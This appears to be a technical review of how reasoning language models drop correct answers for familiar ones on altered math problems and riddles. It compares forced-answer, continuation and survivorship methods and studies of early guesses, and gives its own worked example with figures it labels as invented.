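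Some of the gains are very small. Llama3.2-3B doubled its AIME 2024 score from 1.8% to 3.6%, which is about five more correct answers in 280 attempts. For each trained model, the researchers reported the saved version that scored best on the test benchmark. That favours both kinds of training over the untrained model, though it should not favour reversals over duplicates. The results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the trained models became less likely to repeat an original answer or to abandon a correct one.

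### When the old answer stands in the question

A model that answers 30 to the reversed shirt problem may be recalling the answer to the original exercise, or it may have copied the 30 from the question, where it is now the sale price. Every ReverseMath problem has this flaw, because the method always supplies the original answer as a condition.

Two other versions of the GSM8K problems allow a rough check of whether the printed answer encourages copying. GSM-Symbolic keeps the original question but changes its numbers, so the old answer need not appear in the text. The other version is a cruder reversal that stops before the rewriting stage. If the printed answer strongly encouraged copying, ReverseMath and the crude reversal should both produce more repetition of the old answer than GSM-Symbolic. The rates were 1.8% for GSM-Symbolic, 1.4% for ReverseMath and 5.7% for the crude reversal.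 Zhao and colleagues say that reversal produces more repetition than GSM-Symbolic, but their figures support this only for the crude version.

Another problem with that version is that it often contains two questions. In the shirt problem, the model would still be asked for the sale price, then told that it is $30 and asked for the hidden number. If the model answered 30, it might have answered the first question correctly, without copying or remembering anything.

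So printing the old answer does not seem to raise the repetition rate much when the problem reads naturally. But similar totals could have different causes, since memory might produce most of the repeated answers in GSM-Symbolic and copying might produce most of them in ReverseMath. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also changed numbers in MGSM problems and found that Gemini typically repeated its earlier answer less than 10% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable because it comes from a check of whether the edited problems were solvable, with each question asked only once.

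Two small changes to the shirt test would give clearer evidence. One is to keep the original direction and change the discount to 20%. The correct answer is then $32, and 30 does not appear in the question, so a model that answers 30 cannot have copied it.

The other is to reverse a made-up problem with the same structure. A $52 shirt at 25% off costs $39, and the reversed question gives the 39 and asks for the 52. Copying is just as easy here, but there should be no remembered answer. Over many such pairs, the tester can calculate

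excess repetition = repetition rate on familiar problems − repetition rate on unfamiliar controls.

If models repeat 39 as often as 30, copying or misreading is enough to explain both. If they repeat 39 more often, that would suggest familiarity causes the difference, provided the two sets of problems are equally difficult.

### The Riddle Riddle

Riddles avoid some of this trouble, because a small change can remove the trick without putting the old answer in the text. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs 30 riddles with altered versions that can be read literally. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

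Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the responses, and its marks agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred adults, who each answered six items on paper, got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered ones. On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick.

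To test whether the models had memorised the original riddles, the researchers then gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words, asked it to continue word for word, and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text.

| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Originals correct | Altered versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
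| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Better recall of a riddle was associated with higher accuracy on the original and lower accuracy on the altered version. For each standard deviation increase in recall, the odds of a correct answer were multiplied by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. From a starting accuracy of 50%, that is a change to about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version. The lower accuracy on the altered version is hard to explain by general ability, since a stronger model should do better on both.

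Memory cannot fully explain these results, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the same share of riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini answered more than twice as many of the altered versions correctly. It seems to have detected that the trick no longer applied. The study is also observational, and well-known riddles may be both easier to reproduce and harder to alter convincingly.

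Riddles in ordinary language are hard to limit to one correct answer, as the answer key shows. In one original riddle, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth, and the solver must find something he can say to save himself. The paradoxical answer is "He'll be hanged". In the altered version he goes free if he tells the truth, so the intended answer is to tell the truth. But the paradox still works, and the researchers accepted both answers. They had originally planned to accept only the intended answers, and they reached the same conclusions under that rule. This pair can't be used to test for override, because the old answer is still defensible. Other altered riddles are open-ended, such as one whose answer is any vehicle with wheels.

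### From a wrong answer to an abandoned derivation

Even on a flawless test problem, a model that gives the familiar answer may never have derived the correct one. Most of the failed puzzle attempts that Ding and colleagues graded contained no derivation of the correct solution, so counting every failure as an abandoned derivation would have overstated the number of abandoned derivations at least fivefold. Those puzzles were not altered versions of classic puzzles, and the proportion may differ on other problems.

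*The Riddle Riddle* doesn't show whether models derived the correct answer and then abandoned it. All nine models ran with their thinking modes off, and their one-sentence explanations don't record how they reached their answers. A model that explains Monday by saying the horse was called Sunday has used the familiar riddle's trick, but it may never have considered the literal answer.

The repetition rate sets an upper limit on the override rate. An override must end in the conventional answer, so if the conventional answer is the original answer, overrides cannot be more common than repetitions. On the reversed GSM8K problems, overrides could make up at most 1.4% of all responses. The true rate is probably lower, because some repetitions will come from copying or misreading. This limit applies to these open models and problems, and it would be much less informative on a test where models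 often return the familiar answer.

### Recent frontier models

Newer and more capable models do not reliably avoid the familiar answer. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the originals and worst on the altered versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both. Neither model used extended thinking, and either might behave differently with it.

*MedEinst* (2026) found a similar weakness in medical diagnosis by altering the evidence in cases so that the diagnosis a doctor would first expect became wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than less capable models on the ordinary cases, but its "bias trap rate" of 60.90% was significantly higher than theirs. GPT-5 was also highly accurate on ordinary cases but highly susceptible to the trap. Among the models tested, size did not correlate meaningfully with resistance to the trap.

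SimpleBench has more than 200 questions, including trick questions. By the end of June 2026, the top model, Claude Fable, had scored 81.9%, close to the 83.7% scored by a group of nine people. But the benchmark also tests reasoning about space, time and social situations, as Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page explains, so the overall score doesn't separately measure how well a model resists a familiar answer.

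Results for the models of autumn 2026 come from a different kind of paired test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* pairs consistent engineering problems with flawed versions that a model should reject. On a separate set of 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Astra was correct in every run, while only 16 of the problems were solved by GPT-6 Sol in all three of its runs. Strong performance on the solvable problems shows that a model can do the working, but not what it would do if the result contradicted a familiar answer. None of the familiar-answer tests described here includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

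## Measuring how often a correct answer is lost

The share of final answers that match the conventional one is only an upper limit on the override rate, because some of those traces may never have reached the correct answer. To count the traces that did, a tester has to recover the model's answer from partway through its reasoning. The tester can read the answers the model states, stop the trace and force an answer, or let the model continue several times from the same point. These methods measure different things, which is one reason published rates of lost answers differ so widely.

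### Reading the answers in a trace

The simplest method is to list, in order, every answer the model presents as its result in a finished trace. A program can find these answers by searching for stock phrases and boxed results, as Lee and colleagues do in their work on training models against answer drift. It can then compare each answer with the key. On the reversed shirt problem, where 40 is correct, a trace whose answers are 40, 40 and then 30 has lost a correct answer.

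This method needs no extra runs, and it records only what the model wrote without intervention. But it misses answers the model adopts without a stock phrase, like the −1 in the Harry problem. It can also wrongly count answers the model is only testing, like the 30 in "if the answer is 30, the original price would be lower."

A judge model can look for broader changes of direction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted "reasoning shifts", points where a model switches strategy. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and collected more than a million traces at intervals during training. The tasks were competition mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. A program first searched each trace for cues such as "wait" or "actually", and GPT-4o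 then judged whether the strategy had changed. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority view of human annotators (kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The judge flagged 6.31% of traces, but this is not the rate at which correct answers are lost. It can include traces where the model shifts from one wrong method to another, and the search for cues may miss traces where the model replaces a correct answer of 40 with 30 without writing "wait".

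### Forcing an answer partway through

Researchers can force a model to answer partway through its reasoning, even if the trace hasn't stated an answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou and colleagues copied the trace every 512 tokens, ended the reasoning in the copy, and asked for a boxed answer of at most 48 tokens, while the original trace continued unaffected. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line by adding the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer.

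The drawback is that the model might not have given any answer at that point. To check this, Zhou and colleagues cut off 160 traces and closed the reasoning, but left out the request for a boxed answer. In 69.4% of cases the model did not produce one within the next 220 tokens and tended to go back to reasoning, so there was no unforced answer to compare with the forced one. In the rest, the two answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time.

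The spacing of the checkpoints also affects the count. The researchers searched one set of 240 traces for those with a correct forced answer early on and a wrong final answer. They found 5 when they checked every 1,024 tokens, 5 when they checked every 512, and 7 when they checked every 256. The two extra traces had been correct only briefly, between two of the more widely spaced checkpoints. Adding checkpoints to an existing set can only raise the count or leave it unchanged, so a rate is hard to interpret without the spacing.

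Frequent checks also give lucky guesses more chances to be counted as correct answers. A model that picks at random among four options would choose the correct one at least once in ten independent checks with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Forced answers from one trace are far from independent, so the effect is smaller, but a correct answer at a single checkpoint is still weak evidence that the model had solved the problem.

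Caldarella and colleagues argue that the losses they measured are not mainly due to guesswork, which should cause more losses on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. Among questions that a model had answered correctly at some point, 11% of the multiple-choice ones and 24% of the open-ended ones ended with a wrong answer. This is a fair argument against pure chance, although the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty. The researchers also repeated the measurement for one model with three random seeds, two wordings of the forcing sentence and two programs for extracting answers. The order in which questions became solvable stayed much the same, and changing the wording made the largest difference.

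### Continuing from a fixed point

A single trace may lose a correct answer by chance in sampling. To check, a tester can keep the text up to the checkpoint, remove the request for an answer, and sample several new continuations. If most of them end with the correct answer, the original loss was due to chance. If most end with a wrong one, the model was unlikely to keep the correct answer from that point.

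Rerunning the whole question is easier than continuing from a fixed starting text, but it measures something different. If reruns often lose the correct answer too, the problem may simply be hard, and the model may pass through the right answer by chance each time. A fixed starting text removes the variation caused by different openings, but it does not rule out guessing. If the starting text contains a correct guess, most continuations will also go wrong, because nothing in the text supports the guess. A low success rate therefore doesn't show whether the model abandoned a sound derivation or a lucky guess, so the tester has to read the working.

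Token limits can also make further reasoning look more harmful than it is. In an early version of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested 12 points where a trace had been correct before it ended wrong. Answers given immediately were right 80% of the time, and continuations only 16%. But 76% of the continuations had run out of tokens without answering, and the researchers had scored these as wrong. When they later repeated the test with the original token limit and forced an answer from any continuation that reached it, half of the continuations were correct.

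### Stop-now accuracy and finishing accuracy

Forced answers and continuations from the same point give two probabilities. Stop-now accuracy is the probability that a forced answer at that point is correct, and finishing accuracy is the probability that the final answer is correct if the model continues. (Zhou and colleagues call them the commitment and the verdict.) The difference between them is the accuracy that stopping would gain:

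gain from stopping = stop-now accuracy − finishing accuracy.

In one example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with a correct answer. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second, so stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second. A monitor that predicted only the final result would give both traces the same score, even though the model should stop in the first and continue in the second.

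Tracking the prediction over time does not show whether the reasoning is helping or doing harm, because a perfect forecast of the final result already accounts for the effect of further reasoning. If the forecast were 50% and the forecaster could tell that it was about to fall to 40%, it should already be 40%. Its expected next value therefore always equals its present value, which makes it a martingale.

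Stop-now accuracy is under no such constraint and can drift up or down predictably. When the trace ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the two accuracies must meet. It follows that

stop-now accuracy − finishing accuracy = −(expected total of the remaining changes in stop-now accuracy).

For the trace at 75%, further reasoning should lower the quality of the current answer by 25 points on average. The quality may rise and fall along the way, but the equation covers only the total change.

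Developers often train models to score a reasoning step by the share of continuations from it that end in a correct answer, but this share estimates only finishing accuracy. Learned forecasts are also imperfect. When Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, changes in the forecast of the final result were still partly predictable, about as much as changes in the forecast of the current answer. They could not tell whether the classifiers were inaccurate or the activations lacked some of the necessary information.

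The formula for the gain also leaves out the cost of tokens. A user who pays for every token may reasonably stop a trace even if its finishing accuracy is slightly higher than its stop-now accuracy.

### How often continuing loses the answer

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per trace. They took the earliest checkpoint in each trace, up to token 2,048, at which the forced answer was correct, which gave 379 checkpoints. They included traces regardless of how they ended, because selecting traces that ended wrong would have exaggerated the danger of continuing. They then sampled four continuations from each checkpoint.

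Every point started with a correct answer, but 3.6% of the continuations ended without one (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 5.2%). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points. At least one lost it at the other 31. Of those, at least two lost it at 13 points, and all four lost it at 3.

The original traces went on to a wrong answer from only 12 of the 379 points. New continuations from those 12 were correct 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the rest, so the 12 points accounted for about 25 of the roughly 54 wrong continuations. In a separate test with eight continuations from each of the 12, all eight kept the correct answer at two points and none did at two others, so some of the original losses were bad luck and others were close to inevitable.

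The answers at these 12 points were not all secure to begin with. The forced answers used the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed result. In the early version of the experiment, the researchers sampled 16 immediate answers at each point. At least 15 of the 16 were correct at seven points, between 9 and 13 at three others, and only 6 at each of the remaining two. A trace that abandons the correct answer after such a point may never have contained firm reasons for it.

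Whole-question reruns showed the same concentration. The researchers ran the model eight more times on each of the 367 harder MATH-500 problems. In 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%), a forced answer at or before token 2,048 was correct and the final answer was wrong. If every problem had the same risk, about 89 problems would be expected to have at least one such loss, but 57 did, and ten problems accounted for 40% of the losses. A small test set can therefore give a high or low rate depending on whether it includes a few such problems. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, not individual traces.

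Other models had similar rates, from 1.9% for Qwen3.5-2B to 3.4% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate was 3.8% on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. Raising its limit to 16,384 tokens gave a rate of 3.3%, compared with 2.5% for the same traces cut off at 4,096. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and all the tasks were mathematical, so these rates may not hold for frontier models or for questions where general opinion favours a wrong answer.

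### What a misleading hint changes

Forced answers can also change without the model's reasoning going wrong. At 90 of the 379 points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a remark, written as if by the model, that it had made an error and that the correct answer should be a specific wrong number. This number was the model's most frequent wrong answer to that problem at 60 of the points, and the correct answer plus one at the other 30.

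When the model had to answer immediately after the hint, it was correct in only 32.2% of cases and gave the planted number in 64.4%. When it continued instead, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time and the planted number 5.0% of the time. Without the hint, continuations from the same points were correct 94.4% of the time. The hint sharply lowered the accuracy of immediate answers but had little effect on final accuracy, so stopping right after it would have lost many correct answers.

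A vaguer remark, which said the answer was wrong but offered no replacement, had much less effect, and forced answers stayed correct in 91.7% of cases. Naming a number seems to cause most of the losses, which fits the finding in *The Last Word Often Wins* that models tend to repeat a wrong answer written just above. A tester who forces an answer right after a model mentions the conventional one may therefore count a correct answer as lost when the model would have returned to it a few lines later.

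The test provides weaker evidence about how models resist overrides, because the planted numbers were not conventional answers and nothing in the model's own reasoning had led to them. A model that can ignore a stray number may still abandon its own derivation for an answer it has good reason to expect.

### Why accuracy falls among long traces

Plots of accuracy against reasoning length often slope downwards. Zhou and colleagues show that this can happen even when no answer changes, so the slope alone does not establish that models abandon correct answers. For example, if three of four traces are correct, accuracy is 75%. When two of the correct traces finish, one correct and one wrong trace remain, so accuracy among the traces still running drops to 50%.

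This is survivorship, a change in the average that comes from a change in who is left. The researchers separate it from real changes with an exact formula. For two token counts, the change in average accuracy among running traces equals

The change in accuracy among running traces from an earlier count to a later one is the sum of two terms. The first is the change in accuracy of the traces that reach the later count. The second is the accuracy of those same traces at the earlier count minus the accuracy of all traces running at that point.

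Only the first bracketed term concerns how further reasoning changes answers. The table gives both terms in percentage points, summed from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens except in the last row.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | From changed answers | From traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
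| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

In every row, the traces that kept running improved, and the falls came from easier problems finishing early. The last row is the least certain, because the confidence interval for its +7.9 runs from −4.4 to +21.8. The improvements are also net figures, so a group of traces can gain 8 points overall while some of them lose correct answers. The table is therefore not evidence that overrides are absent.

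The same effect probably explains a curve from Caldarella and colleagues, in which the probability that a model is still correct falls to about 0.2 roughly 100 lines after it first reaches the correct answer. Yet most traces that reach a correct answer also end with one. On VMCBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images, the model VL-Rethinker reached the correct answer at some point on 87.0% of questions and finished with it on 79.2%. Its traces there averaged about 20 lines, so the values near 100 lines must come from a few unusually long traces, which are likely to be the ones that go wrong.

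A related selection effect inflates the apparent harm in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study of reasoning shifts. For the smallest model, they report that 2.57% of traces with a shift were correct, against 16.44% of those without one. But by their counts, Rush Hour puzzles supplied about 83% of the shifts, and the model solved almost none of those puzzles with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and the gap of about 18 points shrank to about 8 when the researchers compared traces on the same problem. Traces with shifts still had more errors, but a difficult step in a problem could cause both the shift and the error.

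### The most that stopping could gain

An ideal stopping rule, given the correct answer, would stop each trace at the first checkpoint that produced it. No real rule could do this, but its accuracy sets a limit on what better stopping could achieve. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the ideal rule raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion one. The test sets had 110 and 80 traces, so each gain amounts to two more correct traces, and both confidence intervals reach down to zero. The larger benefit was that the ideal rule used 39% fewer tokens.

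The researchers also replayed 44 workable versions of published and new stopping rules on the smaller model and 21 on the larger one. None improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the smaller model, a rule that stopped when two consecutive forced answers agreed cut accuracy to 65.5%, because models can repeat a wrong answer early on and still correct it later. Some published rules check answers much more often than every 512 tokens, so these replays do not test them at their best.

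Caldarella and colleagues found far larger gains from ideal stopping, such as a rise from 58.3% to 91.7% for Qwen3 on AIME 2025. The gain equals their loss rate by definition, because ideal stopping counts a trace as correct if a forced answer at any point in it is correct, even by a lucky guess. Qwen3's traces on these problems averaged 372.5 lines, so the model had hundreds of chances to hit the right answer. It also answered 25.0% of the problems correctly before writing any reasoning. Some of its losses may therefore be of an early guess or a remembered answer, not a derivation.

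They also tried a practical rule that stopped the trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for several lines. When the rule required five lines, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the reported loss rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The fall in accuracy is believable, but the rise in losses does not fit their definition. Without the rule, 76.6% of questions had a correct answer somewhere in the trace (66.5% kept and 10.1% lost). Cutting those traces short cannot add correct answers, so losses could be at most 76.6 − 64.3 = 12.3%. The two figures may come from different traces or different ways of counting.

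### Why the published rates are not comparable

| Study | What it counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, fresh traces | Correct forced answer by token 2,048, wrong final answer | All traces | 3.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, continuations | Wrong final answer after a correct checkpoint | Continuations from 379 correct points | 3.6% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Correct forced answer after any line or before the first, wrong final answer | All questions | 3.9% to 33.3% |
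| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Change of strategy, according to a judge model | All traces | 6.31% |

Studies use different models and tasks, but they also define a loss differently, and the definition alone can change the rate severalfold. In one set of 367 traces, Zhou and colleagues found 10 losses (2.7%) under their main rule, and 8 when they required two consecutive correct checkpoints. They found 40 (10.9%) when they counted every trace whose forced answer ever changed from right to wrong, although most of those traces recovered before the end.

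The denominator matters as much, because a trace can lose a correct answer only if it has reached one. On AIME 2024, the same researchers found no losses in 120 traces from their smallest model, but only 12 of those traces had a correct answer early enough to lose. Zero losses in 12 traces is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%. On MATH-500, there were 100 losses in 2,936 traces, or 3.4%. Counting only the 2,089 traces with an early correct answer raises the rate to 4.8%. The same correction raises the rate for Qwen3 on AIME 2025 from 33.3% to about 36%.

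The rate at which a model loses correct answers also leaves out the wrong answers it corrects. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran their smallest model on the mathematics problems, then asked it again with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones, about 23% of those it had originally got right. Some of these changes would have happened in any second attempt, because sampling alone can change an answer. Still, the example shows that a model can lose a large share of its correct answers and do better overall.

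### Calculating an override rate

Given a set of modified problems and matching controls, a tester can isolate overrides by following each trace from the answer it first adopts to the answer it ends with. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Mark the first answer that each trace presents as its result. Hide the rest of the trace from the marker, so that the ending cannot influence the label.
2. Where that answer is correct, check that the working above it derives it.
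3. Sort those traces by their final answer.
4. Repeat the procedure on the control problems.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a tester collects 500 traces.

| First adopted answer | Final answer | Traces (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 276 |
| Correct | Conventional | 15 |
| Correct | Another wrong answer | 9 |
| Conventional | Correct | 90 |
| Wrong or none | Wrong or none | 110 |

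The first adopted answer is correct in 300 traces, so the override rate is

15 / 300 = 5%.

The broader rate of correct-answer loss is (15 + 9) / 300 = 8%. The denominator excludes 200 of the 500 traces because they did not begin with a correct answer. Including them would lower the override rate to 15 / 500 = 3%. If the traces are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the override rate is about 3% to 8%. The interval would be wider if many of the traces came from the same few problems.

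This denominator excludes the 90 traces that reach the correct answer later. A tester who wanted to count every trace that adopts the correct answer at any point would divide by 390 and get 3.8%, assuming that none of the remaining 110 ever adopts it. Either choice is defensible if the tester states it, but starting from the first adopted answer keeps losses and corrections separate.

The control shows whether the conventional answer has any special pull. For each control problem, the tester writes down a matched value, the wrong number that corresponds to the conventional answer. In the made-up shirt problem, where a $52 shirt sells for $39, the matched value is 39. Suppose that 300 control traces first adopt the correct answer and that 1 of them ends at the matched value, a rate of 0.3%. The excess is then

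5.0% − 0.3% = 4.7 percentage points.

If 14 control traces had ended at the matched value instead, the excess would be only 0.3 points, too little to attribute to familiarity. Even a large excess does not show why the model switched. Forcing the model to answer before it starts reasoning can show whether it favoured the conventional answer from the start.

Reconsideration helps overall in this example. It makes 24 correct answers wrong but turns 90 conventional answers into correct ones. If every trace stopped at its first adopted answer, accuracy would be 300 / 500 = 60%, compared with 366 / 500 = 73.2% for the final answers. A fix that discouraged the model from changing its answer could prevent all 15 overrides and still make it much less accurate.

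None of the three studies compared here gives this conditional rate among its main results. Zhou et al. and Caldarella et al. record whether a final answer is wrong, but not whether it is the answer a reader would expect. Caldarella et al. also had a judge model sort 4,842 lost answers by cause, and found that visual and logical errors outnumbered arithmetic ones. Their logical category includes unjustified changes of answer, so it may contain overrides, but it also covers contradictions and irrelevant detours. In ReverseMath, Zhao et al. report how often models end at the original answer, but not in how many of those cases the model had first adopted the correct one.

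## Finding out why the model switched

An override rate measures how often a model gives up a correct answer for the conventional one, but not why. In the reversed shirt problem, for example, a model derives $40, gives it as the price and then ends with $30. The model may have favoured $30 from the moment it read the question. It may have written "$30" somewhere in the trace and then repeated the last answer it had stated. Or it may have failed to recognise that the working behind $40 was sound.

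Under each explanation, a different change to the text should prevent the switch, so an experimenter can test the explanation by making that change. Researchers have tested all three ideas, mostly on open models released in 2024 and 2025. But they measured longer reasoning, the repetition of planted answers and the rejection of inserted solutions rather than overrides, so each result needs some care when used to explain why a model abandons its derivation.

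### An early guess that pulls the model back

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and keeps rechecking its work when the result disagrees with the guess. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 counts the letter R in "strawberry". It spells out the word, finds three, and then writes that it thought there were two. It recounts several times, at one point writing, "But I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs," before giving the correct answer, three.

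To observe the guess, the researchers ended the model's reasoning before it began, so that it answered immediately. They sampled 16 answers with each of four wordings, for a total of 64 direct answers per question. They then measured the distance from these to the answer the model gave after full reasoning. For numerical questions, the distance is the average absolute difference. If 48 of the direct answers were 2, the other 16 were 3, and the final answer was 3, the distance would be 48/64 = 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, it is the share of direct answers that differ from the final one.

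The experiment covered DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The questions came from five sets: letter counting in English, letter counting in Chinese, logic problems, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Direct answers were often wrong. On AIME 2024, R1's most common direct answer was correct for 3.3% of the problems, compared with 76.7% after reasoning.

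The researchers split each question set in half by distance. In all 15 combinations of model and question set, the half with the more distant guesses had longer traces, by 14.6% to 43.1%. Most of the extra length came after the first answer, because the traces took about the same number of tokens to reach one whatever the distance. This is some evidence against the possibility that harder questions caused both the bad guesses and the long reasoning. One exception was R1 on the logic problems, where the questions with the closest guesses also took the fewest tokens to reach a first answer.

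We can learn little about overrides from this correlation because the distance is between the model's guess and its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If a model guesses $30, derives $40 and goes back to $30, the distance is zero, so the analysis would count this as a case where the guess and the reasoning agreed.

#### Removing the question and planting a guess

A correlation cannot show that the guess causes the extra checking, so Dang and colleagues ran two interventions on the 14-billion-parameter model.

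In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt once the trace had reached an answer, then let the model continue from its own working. If L is the original length of the output, L′ its length after the deletion and P the point where the first answer appeared, the saving is

(L − L′) / (L − P).

On AIME 2024, L was 10,796 tokens, L′ was 7,706 and P was 5,023, so the deletion removed 53.5% of the text that followed the first answer. On the other four sets it removed between 31.1% and 35.8%.

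Deleting the question removes the source of the guess, but it leaves the model with less to check its work against. But the gap between questions with close and distant guesses also shrank, from 31.5% to 15.2% on Chinese letter counting and from 43.1% to 12.5% on AIME 2024. Having less to check against would not obviously shorten the two groups' traces by such different amounts.

The second intervention changed the guess itself. The researchers chose the 500 Chinese letter-counting questions with the closest guesses and the 500 with the most distant ones. For each question, they trained the model on 50 versions of a plain statement, such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'". The statements were false for the questions with close guesses and true for the others. The researchers also trained control models on unrelated statements of the same kind.

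| Questions | Training statements | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close guesses | False, unrelated | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Close guesses | False, about these questions | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Distant guesses | True, unrelated | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Distant guesses | True, about these questions | 412.1 | 76.6% |

False statements lengthened the reasoning by 28%, and true ones shortened it by 31%. The question and the prompt stayed the same, so this is the study's best evidence that a belief about the answer affects how long the model reasons.

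#### Where the guess might act

Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. Dang and colleagues compared these weights at ordinary points in a trace and at points where the model was about to reconsider, for example by writing "wait". For a token at position p, they divided the average weight on the question's tokens by 1/p, the weight each token would receive if the model spread its attention evenly. In layers 21 to 30 of 48, this score rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to reconsider.

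The researchers suggest that looking back at the question brings back the guess. They describe the other layers inconsistently, reporting the same trend in a caption but no marked rise in an appendix. The rise could also have nothing to do with the guess, because a model that rereads the question to check a condition would show it too.

A further test supports the idea that the guess persists. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the model's most common direct answer, a number from 1 to 5, from its internal activations. The classifier was right 85% of the time with activations from the question and over 72% of the time with activations from points where the model reconsidered. The five numbers may not be equally common guesses, so a classifier without useful information might score well above 20%.

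#### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

The two interventions are good evidence that a conflicting guess lengthens reasoning, at least in one 14-billion-parameter model. The evidence that it causes wrong final answers is much weaker. In both traces Dang and colleagues print in full, the model doubts or rechecks a correct answer and keeps it.

The planted guesses come closest to producing an override. False statements lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, or about 30 of the 500 questions. If the model counted correctly in those 30 cases and then switched to the planted number, the result would closely resemble an override. But an accuracy score doesn't show which wrong number the model gave, or whether it first reached the right one. Training on a false count might also have made the model worse at counting.

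Deleting the question raised the number of problems solved from 11 to 14 out of 30 on AIME 2025, and from 19 to 20 on AIME 2024, with one attempt per problem. The researchers attribute the gains mostly to traces that had been stuck repeating the same text and now reached an answer. Such loops were more common when the guess was far from the last number in the trace (6.6% versus 2.8% on Chinese letter counting). However, a model stuck in a loop gives no answer, which is a different failure from giving the conventional one.

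They also tracked the guess through the reasoning by forcing the model to answer after every sentence. In 100 questions where the usual guess was 2 and the correct answer was 3, the guess disappeared from the forced answers, on average, after a single step, in which the model spelled out the word. In a subset with stronger guesses, it faded gradually. However, the researchers had picked only questions where the model's final answer was 3, so the sample could not include cases where the model returned to 2 for good.

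So an early guess is still a plausible cause of overrides, though this study did not test it directly. *The Riddle Riddle* found that better recall of a riddle went with lower accuracy on its altered version, which supports this explanation but does not show when the remembered answer takes over.

#### Shorter traces did not remove the influence

Dang and colleagues also tried four existing ways to shorten reasoning. Two train the model on traces cut soon after the first correct answer, one by direct imitation and the other by teaching the model to prefer the short trace to the long one. SEAL adjusts the model's internal activations so that it reconsiders less. PROBE stops the trace when a classifier classifies the current answer as likely to be correct. The table gives the results for Chinese letter counting.

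| Method | Accuracy | Tokens, close guesses | Tokens, distant guesses | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 935 | 1,229 | 31.5% |
| Question deleted | 72.9% | 727 | 838 | 15.2% |
| Imitation of short traces | 78.9% | 451 | 572 | 26.7% |
| Preference for short traces | 76.7% | 555 | 813 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 77.4% | 581 | 805 | 38.5% |
| PROBE | 73.1% | 703 | 913 | 29.9% |

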